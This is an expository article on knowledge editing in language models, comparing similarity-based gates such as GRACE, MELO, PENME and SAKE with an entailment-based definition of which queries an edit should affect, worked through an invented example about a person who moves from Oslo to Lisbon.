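# Which queries a knowledge edit should affect: similarity, entailment and ripple-effect definitions of scope

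## What an edit should change, and what a gate has to decide

Knowledge editing methods change single facts that a language model relies on, without retraining the model. A fact may need changing because it is out of date, as when a company has replaced its director, or because the model learned something false. An editor, the program that makes the change, takes one correction and tries to bring the model's answers into line with it. A correction usually changes the correct answers to some other questions too, but leaves almost all answers as they were. The questions whose correct answers change make up the edit's scope, and researchers define scope in several ways that disagree even on ordinary cases.

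Most of this work writes a fact as a triple of subject, relation and object. For a running example, take an invented world with two people in it. Ada Venn founded Larch Labs, Tom Berg founded Fir Labs, and both live in Oslo. One of the fact triples in this world is (Ada Venn, lives in, Oslo). An edit is a request to replace the object of a triple, or to add a new triple. Edit 1 moves Ada to Lisbon:

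(Ada Venn, lives in, Oslo) → (Ada Venn, lives in, Lisbon)

Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, call an edit a modification if it replaces a fact the model has already learned and an injection if it adds a new one. The same request is therefore an injection for a model that never learned where Ada lives. The paper also distinguishes relations that take one object from relations that take many. A person has one date of birth but may have several siblings, and adding a sibling leaves the earlier ones in place. "Lives in" counts here as a relation with one object, so Lisbon replaces Oslo.

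### The gate and the answer

Some editors change the model's weights, the numbers learned in training that every answer depends on. Memory-based editors leave the weights unchanged and store the edits outside the model. *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models* (2026) describes such methods as updating only an external knowledge base, such as a text corpus. Singh (2026), in *On Scope Classification and Current Knowledge-Editing Benchmarks*, presents INLAY, a memory-based editor that stores each edit as a row in a table. Writing a row takes 5 to 15 milliseconds and requires no training, and deleting the row removes the edit.

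Keeping edits as stored text requires a decision at every query about whether that text should affect the answer. For example, if somebody asks where Tom lives and the store holds a note about Ada, something must decide whether to use the note. The component that decides this is the gate. Stored text does damage when it reaches the wrong queries. In *Editing Large Language Models*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2023) tested IKE, an editor that places the edited fact and some demonstrations in the model's prompt. With the model GPT-J, only 59% of the answers to unrelated questions stayed the same on zsRE, a set of factual questions, and 36% on CounterFact, a set of deliberately false edits. They suggest that the added text affects unrelated inputs.

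A gate has to decide whether any stored edit applies to a query and, if so, which one. *Diagnosing and Mitigating Evidence Misgrounding in Multimodal Knowledge Editing* (2026) describes an editor for questions about images that first retrieves one stored edit, then uses a separate check to decide whether to apply it. The check is necessary because, as Singh notes, retrieval always returns something. If the store contains only Edit 1, then Edit 1 is the nearest edit even to a question about Mount Everest. Zhang and Huang (2026), in *When to Write and When to Suppress*, make both decisions with one router, which picks a single record or none.

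The step that produces the new answer comes after the gate and can fail on its own. Mitchell, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Memory-Based Model Editing at Scale*, used separate networks for the two jobs, a scope classifier for when the prediction should change and a counterfactual model for how. Li, Xu and Xu (2026), in *ALOE*, make the same distinction between an "address problem" and a "write problem", although their editor isn't memory-based and has its gates built into one layer of the model. After 839 CounterFact edits, the new facts were in place, but most rewordings of the original requests didn't reach them. On a scale from zero to one, the gates opened to 0.860 on average for the original requests and to 0.057 for the rewordings.

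The reverse failure can occur when a query asks which country Ada lives in. A gate that selects Edit 1 is correct, but an answer step that can only repeat the stored object will print "Lisbon". INLAY has this limitation, as Singh acknowledges. For such an editor, the gate hardly matters on this query, because the answer is "Norway" if the gate selects no edit and "Lisbon" if it selects Edit 1, and both are wrong.

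### Scope in the 2022 definition

Mitchell and colleagues define the scope of an edit as the set of inputs whose correct output the edit affects. Their example is an edit that makes Boris Johnson the UK prime minister. Its scope contains rewordings of "Who is the UK PM?", as well as "Boris Johnson is the PM of where?" and the true-or-false question whether Theresa May holds the office. Inputs in this set are in-scope, and all others are out-of-scope. They call an in-scope input hard if answering it requires reasoning from the edit, and an out-of-scope input hard if it closely resembles the edit in meaning. The scope of several edits together is the union of their individual scopes.

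CounterFact edits are deliberately false, such as the claim that the Space Needle is in Paris. The true label therefore has to be the one that would be correct if the edit were true. From here on, "scope" means the set of queries whose correct answers change once one accepts the edit.

This definition is attractive because it doesn't depend on wording, but it provides no procedure, so applying it requires already knowing which answers change. Mitchell and colleagues concede that the correct scope "may be unknown or ambiguous", and they use two sampling functions instead. Given an edit, the function $I$ produces an in-scope input and its answer, either automatically (for example by translating a question into another language and back) or from hand-made annotations. The function $O$ produces an out-of-scope input, either from annotations or by taking near neighbors in an embedding space, where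 each text is a list of numbers and texts with similar meanings lie close together.

The samplers $I$ and $O$ therefore define scope for a trained gate. Two tests in the same paper use identical edits and differ only in their samplers. In the easier test, $I$ returns rewordings and $O$ returns random questions. In the harder one, $I$ also returns entailed facts and true-or-false questions, while $O$ selects questions whose embeddings lie close to the edit. Training on the first pair of samplers gives a gate no signal for learning the scope defined by the second. A question close to the edit can also be in scope. For example, "In which country does Ada live?" is close to Edit 1, and the edit changes its answer.

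Later papers often cite this definition but formalize a narrower one. Yao and colleagues say that the in-scope set usually consists of the edit and its "equivalence neighborhood", and their formula requires the edited model to give the edit's own answer on every in-scope input. This excludes the country question, because its new answer is Portugal, not Lisbon. They test aliases and one-step consequences separately and call this portability. *Multiplicative Orthogonal Sequential Editing for Language Models* (2026) describes scope as a neighborhood of inputs semantically connected to the edited knowledge. That description could include the question of where Ada was born, but the paper's notation uses much the same narrow set as Yao and colleagues.

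### One edit and eight queries

Fixed cases make the disagreements easier to see. Suppose that Ada Venn also writes under the pen name Mira Holt, and that "Ada" alone always means Ada Venn.

| Query | Before Edit 1 | After Edit 1 | What one must know besides the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| "What is Ada Venn's home city?" (paraphrase) | Oslo | Lisbon | Only that this wording asks where she lives |
| "In which city does Ada Penn live?" | Not given | No change | Ada Penn is not Ada Venn |
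| "In which city does Mira Holt live?" (alias) | Oslo | Lisbon | Mira Holt is Ada Venn |
| "In which country does Ada live?" | Norway | Portugal | Oslo is in Norway, Lisbon in Portugal |
| "In which city does the founder of Larch Labs live?" | Oslo | Lisbon | Ada founded Larch Labs |
| "True or false: Ada lives in Oslo" | True | False | A person lives in one city at a time |
| "Where was Ada born?" | Not given | No change | Moving house does not change a birthplace |
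| "Where does Ada work?" | Not given | Unsettled | Where Larch Labs has its office, whether Ada still works there, whether she commutes |

The last column lists background facts, the facts besides the edit that we assume when working out its consequences. Some seem too obvious to write down, but a gate still needs a source for them to get these queries right.

An edit to Ada Venn changes the answer to a query about "Mira Holt", a name that shares nothing with hers, but not to one about "Ada Penn", which differs by one letter. A single fact about identity separates the two cases. If Ada Venn had married and taken the name Penn, "Ada Penn" would be an alias for her, and the edit would change the answer to the same query.

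Whether the country query is in scope depends on the edit's new object as well as its subject and relation. If Edit 1 had moved Ada to Bergen, the answer would have stayed Norway, and the query would have been out of scope under the 2022 definition. So a gate cannot decide scope just from the fact that the query concerns Ada's residence; it also needs information about which country each city is in. If the gate fires anyway in the Bergen case, the answer will still be correct as long as the answer step can infer Norway from Bergen.

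The answer to the founder query changes even though the query never names Ada. The same question about Fir Labs is worded almost identically, but its answer stays the same because it concerns Tom. Cohen and colleagues call such knock-on changes ripple effects, and their benchmark puts the alias, country and founder queries in three separate categories.

Whether the edit answers the true-or-false query depends largely on what the store holds. A record that Lisbon replaced Oslo is enough to answer it. But many stores keep only the new statement. For example, the records that Zhang and Huang build for CounterFact consist of the prompt followed by the new object. "Ada Venn lives in Lisbon" implies that she doesn't live in Oslo only if each person has one home city. The query's new answer, "False", also doesn't appear in the edit.

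A gate that searches for the subject's name fails on the birthplace query, even though that query looks easy. Zhang and Huang tried such a gate on zsRE, where the questions that should get no edit often share the edited subject, and it wrongly attached an edit to every one of those questions.

Edit 1 does not settle where Ada works. She may have moved her office to Lisbon, or she may work from home or fly to Oslo on Mondays. Hase, Hofweber and colleagues (2024), in *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing*, call this the problem of many possible worlds. They ask where the UK prime minister lives if no longer at 10 Downing Street, and find several options with little reason to prefer one. Benchmark builders sometimes choose one anyway. In Cohen and colleagues' example of ripple effects, an edit that gives the footballer Lionel Messi a new team also changes his country of residence. That is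 a sensible guess about footballers, but similar reasoning in reverse, from home to workplace, would move Ada's job to Lisbon. Under the 2022 definition, the workplace query has no status until someone specifies which background facts survive the edit, yet the gate must still either fire or not fire.

### Paraphrase accuracy and locality

Two measures dominate the literature. Paraphrase accuracy, which many papers call generalization, is the share of rewordings of the edit to which the edited model gives the new object. Locality, or specificity, is the share of out-of-scope queries whose answers stay as they were. With $f$ for the model before the edit, $f_e$ for the model after it, and $x$ drawn from the out-of-scope queries $O$, Yao and colleagues define

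$$\text{locality} = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim O}\;\mathbb{1}\{f_e(x) = f(x)\}.$$

For a memory-based editor, locality largely measures the gate. When INLAY's gate doesn't fire, its output is bit-for-bit identical to the unedited model's, so it can lose locality only when the gate fires. This isn't true of every design, since Zhang and Huang send the queries their router rejects through an extra module trained to favor the old answer. In a design like INLAY's, a gate that never fires has perfect locality, so locality means little without paraphrase accuracy. GRACE, which keeps edits in a codebook and applies one only near a stored key, comes close to this case. In Li and colleagues' runs on CounterFact with Llama-2-7B, it preserved 97.2% of the out-of-scope answers but gave the new object on only 0.3% of the paraphrases.

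The choice of out-of-scope queries matters just as much. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) measured accuracy on unrelated zsRE facts. The unedited model scored 24.2%, and the scores after applying each of seven editors ranged from 23.2% to 24.9%, so this test showed no clear damage. Their own CounterFact dataset tests neighbors, which are subjects for whom the original object is also correct. Tom is a neighbor for Edit 1, and the model passes if it still assigns Oslo a higher probability than Lisbon as his home. The unedited model passed 78.1% of these tests, and the same model passed 40.4% after plain fine-tuning on the edit.

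Many evaluations also compare the edited model's output with a reference answer rather than with its output before the edit. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?*, checked 2,000 zsRE locality queries against an unedited Llama 3 model. Its responses agreed with the dataset on about a third of the queries, and within that third its output matched the reference string only about 0.5% of the time, so even an unedited model would fail such a test. They propose measuring how far the edit shifts the model's output distribution, which is closer to what "stay as they were" means.

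Five of the eight queries about Ada count toward neither paraphrase accuracy nor locality as papers usually compute them. The paraphrase counts toward paraphrase accuracy, and Ada Penn and the birthplace count toward locality. The answers to the alias, country, founder and true-or-false queries all change, but those queries aren't plain rewordings, and the workplace query has no agreed answer to score. A careless locality test can even penalize a correct change. *UniEdit* (2025), a benchmark for knowledge editing, includes a criterion that responses about the edited subject should stay the same for every relation except the edited one. Read literally, that criterion marks "Portugal" as damage if "country of residence" counts as a separate relation. Cohen and colleagues restrict their version to relations whose objects the edited object does not influence, so whoever builds the test has to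 know beforehand which relations those are.

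## Scope as closeness in wording or embedding space

Mitchell and colleagues' definition gives no procedure for deciding whether a query is in scope. The simplest one is to count a query as in scope if it is similar enough to the request that created the edit. This works to the extent that texts are close together when they have the same meaning and far apart when they don't. Even a crude measure of closeness is enough to find exceptions.

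The prompt of Edit 1, the text whose answer the edit replaces, is "In which city does Ada Venn live?" Each score below is the number of distinct words a query shares with this prompt divided by the number of distinct words in the two combined, so a query with identical wording scores 1. "Venn's" counts as "Venn".

| Query | Word overlap | Does Edit 1 change the answer? |
|---|---|---|
| "In which city does Ada Penn live?" | 0.75 | No |
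| "In which country does Ada live?" | 0.63 | Yes |
| "In which city does Mira Holt live?" | 0.56 | Yes |
| "In which city does Tom Berg live?" | 0.56 | No |
| "In which city does the founder of Larch Labs live?" | 0.42 | Yes |
| "In which city does the founder of Fir Labs live?" | 0.42 | No |
| "What is Ada Venn's home city?" | 0.30 | Yes |

No cut-off separates the yes rows from the no rows. A gate that accepts the paraphrase at 0.30 also accepts everything above it, including three questions about other people. Tied scores are a harder problem. "Mira Holt" and "Tom Berg" each replace the same two words of the prompt, and the Mira Holt query is in scope only because Mira Holt is Ada's pen name. The founder queries tie for a similar reason.

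Embeddings handle paraphrases better than word counts do, because a model can place "home city" near "in which city does she live". But they don't automatically break ties in word counts. An encoder whose training data didn't include the name Mira Holt has no basis for placing it nearer to Ada than to Tom.

### How a distance gate works

A distance gate needs a threshold and an encoder, which turns a text into a vector (a list of numbers). When an edit arrives, the editor encodes the edit prompt and stores the vector as a key, along with whatever it needs to produce the new answer. When a query arrives, the editor encodes it too and looks up the nearest key. If the distance is below the threshold, the gate selects that edit. Otherwise, the unedited model answers the query.

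Hartvigsen, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues (2022), in *Aging with GRACE*, take the keys from inside the edited model. Their key is a hidden state, the vector that reaches one chosen layer when the model reads the edit prompt. Each key $k_i$ has its own threshold, a radius $\epsilon_i$. For a query with hidden state $h$, the gate finds the nearest key by Euclidean distance $d$ and checks that key's radius:

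$$i^* = \arg\min_i d(h, k_i), \qquad \text{fire edit } i^* \text{ if } d(h, k_{i^*}) < \epsilon_{i^*}.$$

If the gate fires, a vector stored with the key replaces the layer's output, and the remaining layers turn it into the new answer. The gate checks only the nearest key. Suppose a query lies 2.5 from Ada's key, which has radius 3, and 2 from Tom's key, which has radius 1. The query gets no edit because Tom's key is nearer and the query is outside its radius, even though it is inside Ada's.

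Every new key starts with the same radius, $\epsilon_{\text{init}}$. A larger starting radius reaches more rewordings but also interferes with more unrelated inputs. Hartvigsen and colleagues tested this on a small T5 model across 3,000 zsRE edits, holding out some rewordings of each question. Larger radii did better on the held-out rewordings, but keys from a late layer did not generalize to them at all.

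### Radii that depend on the other edits

GRACE adjusts its radii as new edits arrive. If a new edit prompt lies far from every existing key, GRACE adds a key for it. If the prompt lies close enough to an existing key that their radii would overlap, GRACE compares the two edits' answers. If the answers match, it enlarges the existing key's radius to include the new prompt. If they differ, it adds a key and sets both radii to half the distance between the two keys.

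Suppose Ada's key has radius 3 and the prompt about Tom's home lies 4 away. If Tom also moves to Lisbon, GRACE extends Ada's radius to cover Tom's prompt, and a question about Ada Penn that falls inside the larger radius now gets "Lisbon" as well. If Tom moves to Madrid instead, both radii shrink to 2, so Edit 1 no longer applies to a rewording of Ada's question at distance 2.5, which it covered before Tom moved. Under the 2022 definition, Tom's new address does not change which questions Edit 1 should affect, so the codebook's scope no longer matches the definition it was supposed to implement.

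GRACE's merging rule saves space when the edits are rewordings of a few questions. On zsRE, GRACE needed 137 keys for 1,000 edits. On a set of corrected biographies, where every new answer was a different sentence, it needed 1,341 keys for 1,392 edits.

*MELO* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2023) uses a similar codebook but groups the keys into clusters, each with a radius around the average of its keys. If a query falls within the radius of the nearest cluster, the closest key in that cluster determines which LoRA block (a small set of added weights) to switch on. Conflicts are more destructive than in GRACE because when a new edit with a different answer lands just outside a cluster, MELO shrinks the cluster and deletes any earlier edits that the smaller radius no longer covers.

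Rizwan, Rosati and colleagues (2025), in *Resolving Lexical Bias in Model Editing*, built such a codebook for 300 edits, adding several paraphrases of each to improve its reach. The final codebook held 1,554 entries, but it had lost 301 keys and reduced radii in 268 conflicts.

A radius is meaningful only for a particular encoder. Yu and colleagues set MELO's initial radius to 1.0 for GPT2-XL, 10 for T5-Large and 75 for T5-Small. A radius that is sensible for one model may accept every query or none with another.

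### Lexical bias

No radius can include a paraphrase of the edit prompt and exclude an unrelated prompt that lies closer to it. This problem arises because prompts that share words lie closer together than prompts that share a meaning, which Rizwan and colleagues call lexical bias. In their example, the edit prompt is "The twin city of Pittsburgh is", and "The twin city of Portsmouth is" often lies closer to it in the models' hidden states than "Pittsburgh is a twin city of" does.

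To measure how common this is, they drew 500 entries from CounterFact and made each into a triplet of the edit prompt, a paraphrase, and an irrelevant prompt with many of the same words. On average, the paraphrases and the irrelevant prompts overlapped with the edit prompt about equally. They ran the triplets through several models, took a vector from every layer, and counted how often the irrelevant prompt was closer to the edit prompt than the paraphrase. The share was lowest in the early layers (apart from the very first), rose through the middle of the network, and dipped slightly toward the end.

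Their remedy, PENME, leaves the model alone and trains a small two-layer network to move its hidden states into a new space. The training uses pairs of prompts. With $D$ for the distance between two prompts after projection and $m$ for a fixed margin, the loss is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}D^2 \;\text{ for an edit and its paraphrase,} \qquad \tfrac{1}{2}\left[\max(0,\; m - D)\right]^2 \;\text{ for an edit and an irrelevant prompt.}$$

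Any distance between an edit and its paraphrase adds to the loss, so training pulls them together. An irrelevant prompt adds to the loss only while it is closer to the edit than the margin $m$, so training pushes it away only until it reaches the margin. Prompts for other, similar edits also count as irrelevant, because otherwise a paraphrase of one edit could end up nearest to the key of another.

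PENME keeps one key per edit and gives each its own threshold,

$$\delta_i = \max_j D(x_i, p_{ij}) + \tau,$$

where $x_i$ is the edit prompt, $p_{ij}$ are its training paraphrases and $\tau$ is an allowance for paraphrases the network hasn't seen. If Ada's farthest training paraphrase lies at 0.4 and $\tau$ is 0.1, her edit fires on queries up to 0.5 away.

The projection removes most of the bias. Rizwan and colleagues trained it on 1,000 CounterFact triplets and tested it on 500 others, using hidden states from each model's second layer. The table gives the share of triplets in which the irrelevant prompt lay closer to the edit than the paraphrase did.

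| Model | Before projection | After projection |
|---|---|---|
| T5-small | 46% | 6.4% |
| GPT2-XL | 10% | 2.8% |
| Llama-2-7b | 11% | 0% |

Lexical bias is therefore a property of particular representations, and training can remove much of it. The test is lenient, though, because it compares one paraphrase with one irrelevant prompt, whereas an edit in use faces many of both. It also compares distances only within one edit. Suppose Ada's paraphrase is at distance 5 from her edit and her irrelevant prompt at distance 6, while Tom's are at distances 2 and 3 from his. Both triplets pass, but no single threshold works for both edits, because any threshold high enough to accept Ada's paraphrase also accepts Tom's irrelevant prompt.

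### The threshold trade-off

On 2,000 CounterFact edits with Llama-2-7b, GRACE had a locality of 0.997 and a paraphrase accuracy of 0.002, nearly the same as in the *ALOE* experiments. PENME had a lower locality, 0.869, but a much higher paraphrase accuracy, 0.906.

Lexical bias alone can't account for GRACE's 0.002, because in Llama-2-7b's second layer the paraphrase was closer than the irrelevant prompt in 89% of triplets before any projection. Rizwan and colleagues attribute the figure to a very low distance threshold. They ran most of the competing editors with a library's default settings but tuned $\tau$ for PENME by grid search, so GRACE's result reflects a single threshold, and perhaps a poor one. MELO's results show how far a setting can shift the trade-off between locality and paraphrase accuracy. With GPT2-XL, it had a locality of 1.000 and a paraphrase accuracy of 0.020 on CounterFact,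 but 0.004 and 1.000 on zsRE.

PENME faces the same trade-off. Raising $\tau$ improves paraphrase accuracy and lowers locality, just as raising a GRACE radius does, but with the projection, PENME loses much less locality for the same gain in accuracy. In their error analysis, Rizwan and colleagues found that the remaining errors arise because training leaves the distances uneven across edits, which gives some edits large thresholds. An irrelevant prompt that lies nearest to one of those edits then triggers it.

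The projection behind the 0.906 was also trained on the edits in the store, though not on the test paraphrases. Anyone adding new edits every day would have to retrain the network or rely on it for edits it wasn't trained on. With a frozen network trained on 2,000 other CounterFact edits, paraphrase accuracy on Llama-2-7b fell to 0.818 and locality stayed at 0.871. The same kind of frozen network did worse on zsRE, with paraphrase accuracy of 0.792 and locality of 0.716. So the projection transfers to new edits of a familiar kind, but less well to another dataset.

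### What paraphrase training leaves out

PENME's training positives are all paraphrases. Each edit has one from CounterFact and three written by ChatGPT. The loss does not specify where "In which country does Ada live?" should go relative to Edit 1. If the store also contained an edit to the country where Ada lives, that edit's prompt and Edit 1's would probably be similar enough to form a negative pair, and training would push them apart.

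The negative examples are also narrow, because CounterFact's out-of-scope prompts all concern neighbors of the edited subject, such as Tom when the edit is about Ada. A network trained on them learns to tell Ada from Tom, but it gets no examples showing that Ada's birthplace and her home are separate facts.

High scores on CounterFact don't reveal either gap. According to the comparison of editing benchmarks in *UniEdit*, CounterFact tests rewordings but not multi-step questions, reversed relations or aliases. Some newer work on models that take images still uses the narrow notion of scope. In *Multimodal Knowledge Edit-Scoped Generalization for Online Recursive MLLM Editing*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) aim to control how far each edit spreads, but they measure in-scope success on semantically equivalent versions of the request.

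Hartvigsen and colleagues acknowledged this limitation before PENME, in GRACE. Their example is an edit that changes the latest pandemic in the U.S. from swine flu to COVID. The edit doesn't change the model's answer about the second-to-last pandemic, although that answer should now be swine flu. The two questions are worded almost identically, so a wider radius would easily cover the second one, but GRACE would then answer "COVID", which is also wrong.

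A distance gate can include entailed queries if someone supplies them. *SAKE* (Scialanga, Laugel and colleagues, 2025) represents each edit by a set of prompts written by a language model or a human expert. For Llama-2-7b on the ripple-effect benchmark of Cohen and colleagues, the set contains 100 paraphrases and about 50 logical implications. If a query lies within a threshold distance of the center of these prompts, SAKE shifts the model's last hidden state with a mapping fitted to turn the old answers into the new ones. The threshold is the same for all edits with a given model and dataset. It is 5.3 for Llama-2-7b on the ripple-effect benchmark and 6.75 on CounterFact.

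SAKE answered 44% of the queries that resemble the country question, 28% of those that resemble the founder question and 53% of the alias queries. ROME, which edits weights, answered 28%, 8% and 48%. These scores depend on both the gate and the answer step. The answer step has a large effect, since the country score dropped from 44% to 21% when Scialanga and colleagues put a simpler shift behind the same gate.

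Queries whose answers should not change are better evidence of how the gate behaves. On questions about the edited subject but a different relation, such as Ada's birthplace, SAKE scored 57%. The paper defines this score as the share of outputs that stay the same, and an output can change only if the gate fires, so by that definition the gate fired on at least 43% of these questions. If the scoring used reference answers instead, some of the failures could be errors that the unedited model also makes. A region wide enough to include implications about Ada seems to include many other questions about her as well.

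*Towards Localized and Disentangled Knowledge Editing for Multimodal Large Language Models* (Gu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to testing the distances themselves. Its editor, LDKE, handles questions about images and has a gate that chooses between the edited and the original weights. The gate selects the edited weights when the cosine similarity between query and edit (how closely their vectors point in the same direction) is at least 0.5. Its positive training examples are logically related queries, and its negative examples are unrelated questions about similar content.

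In the raw hidden states of BLIP2-OPT, before this training, they found an average similarity to the edit of 0.754 for related queries and 0.677 for unrelated questions about the same image. The average query of either kind would therefore pass a cut-off of 0.5. After training, the averages were 0.697 and 0.300. The gap widened because similarity fell slightly for the related queries and much more for the unrelated questions.

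Averages can hide many individual errors, and the result doesn't carry over well to other models. LDKE preserved 86% of the answers to unrelated questions about the same image with BLIP2-OPT, 65% with Gemma3 and 24% with InternVL3.5. Queries that the gate rejects go through the original weights, so their answers can't change. With InternVL3.5, the gate must therefore have accepted at least 76% of the questions it should have rejected. A distance gate can learn to separate related queries from unrelated ones, but a clean separation on one model is weak evidence that the gate will work on another.

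### One-way relations

More examples can't remove every difficulty, because distance is symmetric and entailment often isn't. Suppose a model has no information about where Ada lives. Adding the fact that she lives in Lisbon determines both her city and her country, but adding the fact that she lives in Portugal determines only her country.

If $a$ is the prompt about her city and $b$ is the prompt about her country, a gate that stores encoded prompts as keys should fire on $b$ when the store contains the city edit, so $d(a, b)$ must be below the threshold. It should not fire on $a$ when the store contains only the country edit, so $d(b, a)$ must be at or above the threshold. But $d(a, b) = d(b, a)$, so a gate with a single encoder and a common threshold fires in both cases or in neither. LDKE is built this way, with one encoder for edits and queries and a fixed cut-off of 0.5.

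If the model had an earlier answer, such as Oslo, the Portugal edit would rule it out, and a careful system would withdraw it. But the system couldn't name the new city, so the two directions would still need different treatment.

The argument does not apply to thresholds that vary by edit. If $d(a, b)$ is 4, the city edit can have a radius of 5 and the country edit a radius of 3, so only the city edit reaches the other's query. GRACE, MELO and PENME all allow different radii, but none sets them by what an edit entails. GRACE and MELO adjust them when edits collide, and PENME uses the distance to the farthest training paraphrase. A radius also extends equally in all directions. If Ada's birthplace query lies 4.5 from the city prompt, a radius of 5 includes both that query and the country query.

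SAKE avoids the symmetry in another way, even though it uses the same threshold for every edit, because its keys are averages over many prompts. Suppose $a$ is at 0 and $b$ is at 4 on a line. If half of the prompts for the city edit are implications about the country, their center is at 2, which is 2 away from $b$. The country edit has no implications about the city, so its center stays at 4, which is 4 away from $a$. With a threshold of 3, the city edit applies to $b$, but the country edit doesn't apply to $a$.

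The general form of this escape is to use separate encoders for edits and queries. Let the gate fire when the dot product of an edit vector and a query vector exceeds 0.5, and assign the vectors as follows:

| | City query (1, 0) | Country query (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| City edit (1, 1) | 1, fires | 1, fires |
| Country edit (0, 1) | 0, silent | 1, fires |

Each coordinate represents a question, and an edit's vector has a 1 for every question the edit answers. A classifier that takes the edit and the query together as input also doesn't have to be symmetric.

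A separate edit encoder can also take the new object as input, which many distance gates ignore. GRACE and PENME compute the key from the prompt alone, so moving Ada to Lisbon and moving her to Bergen produce the same key. If the radius is wide enough to include the query about her country, GRACE will answer "Bergen" after the move to Bergen, even though the correct answer is still "Norway".

Separate encoders still compress each text into one vector, which limits what a search can retrieve. Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025) show in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval* that the number of dimensions restricts which sets of documents a search can return as its top $k$ results. For example, suppose 100 stored edits lie around a circle in two dimensions, and a search ranks them by how closely they point in the query's direction. Each edit can come first for some query,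 but the top two are always neighbors on the circle, so only 100 of the 4,950 possible pairs can be the top two. Embeddings in practice have far more dimensions, yet state-of-the-art models failed on the paper's LIMIT dataset, a set of very simple queries based on this result.

*Retrieval Needs Multivectors* (Agarwal, Agrawal and colleagues, 2026) proves that the gap between using one vector per text and using several can be exponential in document ranking. On the paper's benchmark, ANDOR, fine-tuning barely improved single-vector models but substantially improved multi-vector models. Neither benchmark involves knowledge edits, and a gate that picks only one edit is largely unaffected, since any edit on the circle can rank first. The restriction matters when an answer depends on two edits together. If one edit gives Larch Labs a new founder and another moves that founder to Madrid, both must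 be at the top of the list to answer where the founder of Larch Labs lives.

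## Scope as logical consequence

A logical definition of scope counts a query as in scope if the edit changes which answer follows from the facts. Unlike distance gates, it does not use closeness as a proxy for meaning. Stating the definition precisely requires two concepts, entailment and closure.

Premises entail a statement if the statement must be true whenever the premises are. In the standard definition, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logical Consequence* traces to Alfred Tarski, the conclusion has to be true in every model in which the premises are true. One can picture a model in this sense (not a language model) as a possible world in which every statement is either true or false. *AGM Belief Revision, Semantically* (Falakh, Rudolph and Sauerwald, 2021) writes this as a relation between sets of worlds: $\varphi$ entails $\psi$, written $\varphi \models \psi$, if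 $\psi$ is true in every world in which $\varphi$ is true. A single world with true premises and a false conclusion refutes an entailment.

The closure of a set of premises $K$ is the set of all statements that $K$ entails:

$$\mathrm{Cn}(K) = \{\varphi : K \models \varphi\}.$$

The closure of a set of premises contains every premise in the set, and taking the closure again adds nothing. Closure is also monotone, so adding premises never removes a conclusion.

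### Why the edit's own consequences are too few

If the scope of Edit 1 is defined as every query that the edit answers by itself, it excludes the question of which country Ada lives in. "Ada lives in Lisbon" doesn't entail "Ada lives in Portugal", because there is a possible world in which Lisbon is a city in Brazil. The inference needs both the triple (Lisbon, in country, Portugal) and a rule that anyone who lives in a city lives in the country that city belongs to. The rule is needed because nothing in the form of the two triples connects "lives in" with "in country".

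People rarely notice such rules because they are part of knowing what the words mean. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of inferring that Peter is Greg's cousin from the premise that Peter is Greg's mother's brother's son. Anyone who understands family terms accepts this inference, but it depends on the meaning of "cousin" and not on the form of the sentences. Philosophers call this a material consequence, as opposed to a formal one. A program that applies only formal rules needs the meaning of "cousin" as an extra premise. The background facts for Edit 1 therefore have to include rules as well as triples.

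Liu, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *EVEDIT*, call this background the "deduction anchor", meaning the existing facts assumed true throughout the edit. Their "editing boundary" is everything that follows from the anchor and the edit together. They argue that with an empty anchor, the boundary contains only paraphrases of the edit. They attribute this narrow notion to Mitchell and colleagues. That seems unfair, because the 2022 scope includes the question about Theresa May, which the edit can't answer without the background fact that the UK has one prime minister at a time.

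However, the editing boundary is too large to serve as the scope. Because closure is monotone, the boundary contains everything that follows from the anchor alone. If the anchor includes the fact that Tom lives in Oslo, that fact is within the boundary of Edit 1, even though Ada's move doesn't affect it. Identifying what the edit changes requires comparing the consequences before and after it.

### A definition by changed answers

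Let $K$ be the facts and rules that one accepts before the edit, and let $K_e$ be the set that replaces it after edit $e$. For Edit 1, $K_e$ is $K$ with Lisbon in place of Oslo in one triple. A query $q$ is a statement with a blank in it, such as "Ada lives in the country of ___". Its answers are the objects that turn it into an entailed statement:

$$\mathrm{ans}(q, K) = \{o : K \models q(o)\}.$$

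The scope of the edit is then the set of queries whose answers differ between the two sets of facts:

$$\mathrm{scope}(e \mid K) = \{q : \mathrm{ans}(q, K) \neq \mathrm{ans}(q, K_e)\}.$$

The answer to the country query is Norway under $K$ and Portugal under $K_e$, so the query is in scope. $K$ contains no birthplace, so the birthplace query has no answer under either $K$ or $K_e$ and is out of scope.

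The answer to a true-or-false query is "true" if the facts entail the statement, "false" if they entail its negation, and "unknown" otherwise. If $K_e$ lacks the rule that a person has one home city, or the fact that Oslo and Lisbon are different cities, Edit 1 changes the answer for "Ada lives in Oslo" from "true" to "unknown" rather than "false". The query is in scope in both cases because its answer changes.

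Scope depends on $K$. If $K$ lacks the fact that Mira Holt is Ada's pen name, the query about Mira Holt has no answer before or after the edit, so it is out of scope. Similarly, Edit 1 affects the workplace query if $K$ has a rule that people work in the city where they live, but not if $K$ just records that Ada works in Oslo. Two editors with different background facts can therefore disagree about the scope of the same edit without either being wrong. Their disagreement becomes one about what belongs in $K$, which the definition doesn't settle.

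Swapping a single triple also works only if $K$ doesn't store consequences of the old one. Many databases would list Norway separately as Ada's country of residence. If that triple remains after the edit, the country query returns two answers, Norway from the old triple and Portugal from the rule. The edit must therefore remove the stale triple too, and choosing which facts to remove is a separate problem.

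### Changed answers and dependence

If an edit moves Ada from Oslo to Bergen, the query about which country she lives in is out of scope, because the answer is still Norway. But the query does depend on where she lives, because its answer used to follow from Oslo being in Norway and now follows from Bergen being in Norway.

A query depends on a triple if at least one replacement object would change the query's answer. The queries that depend on Ada's home are the union of the scopes of all possible edits to that triple, so the scope of any single edit is a subset of them.

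A gate can identify the queries that depend on Ada's home using only the triple's subject, its relation and the background. Identifying the queries whose answers change also requires the new object, which is the place she moves to.

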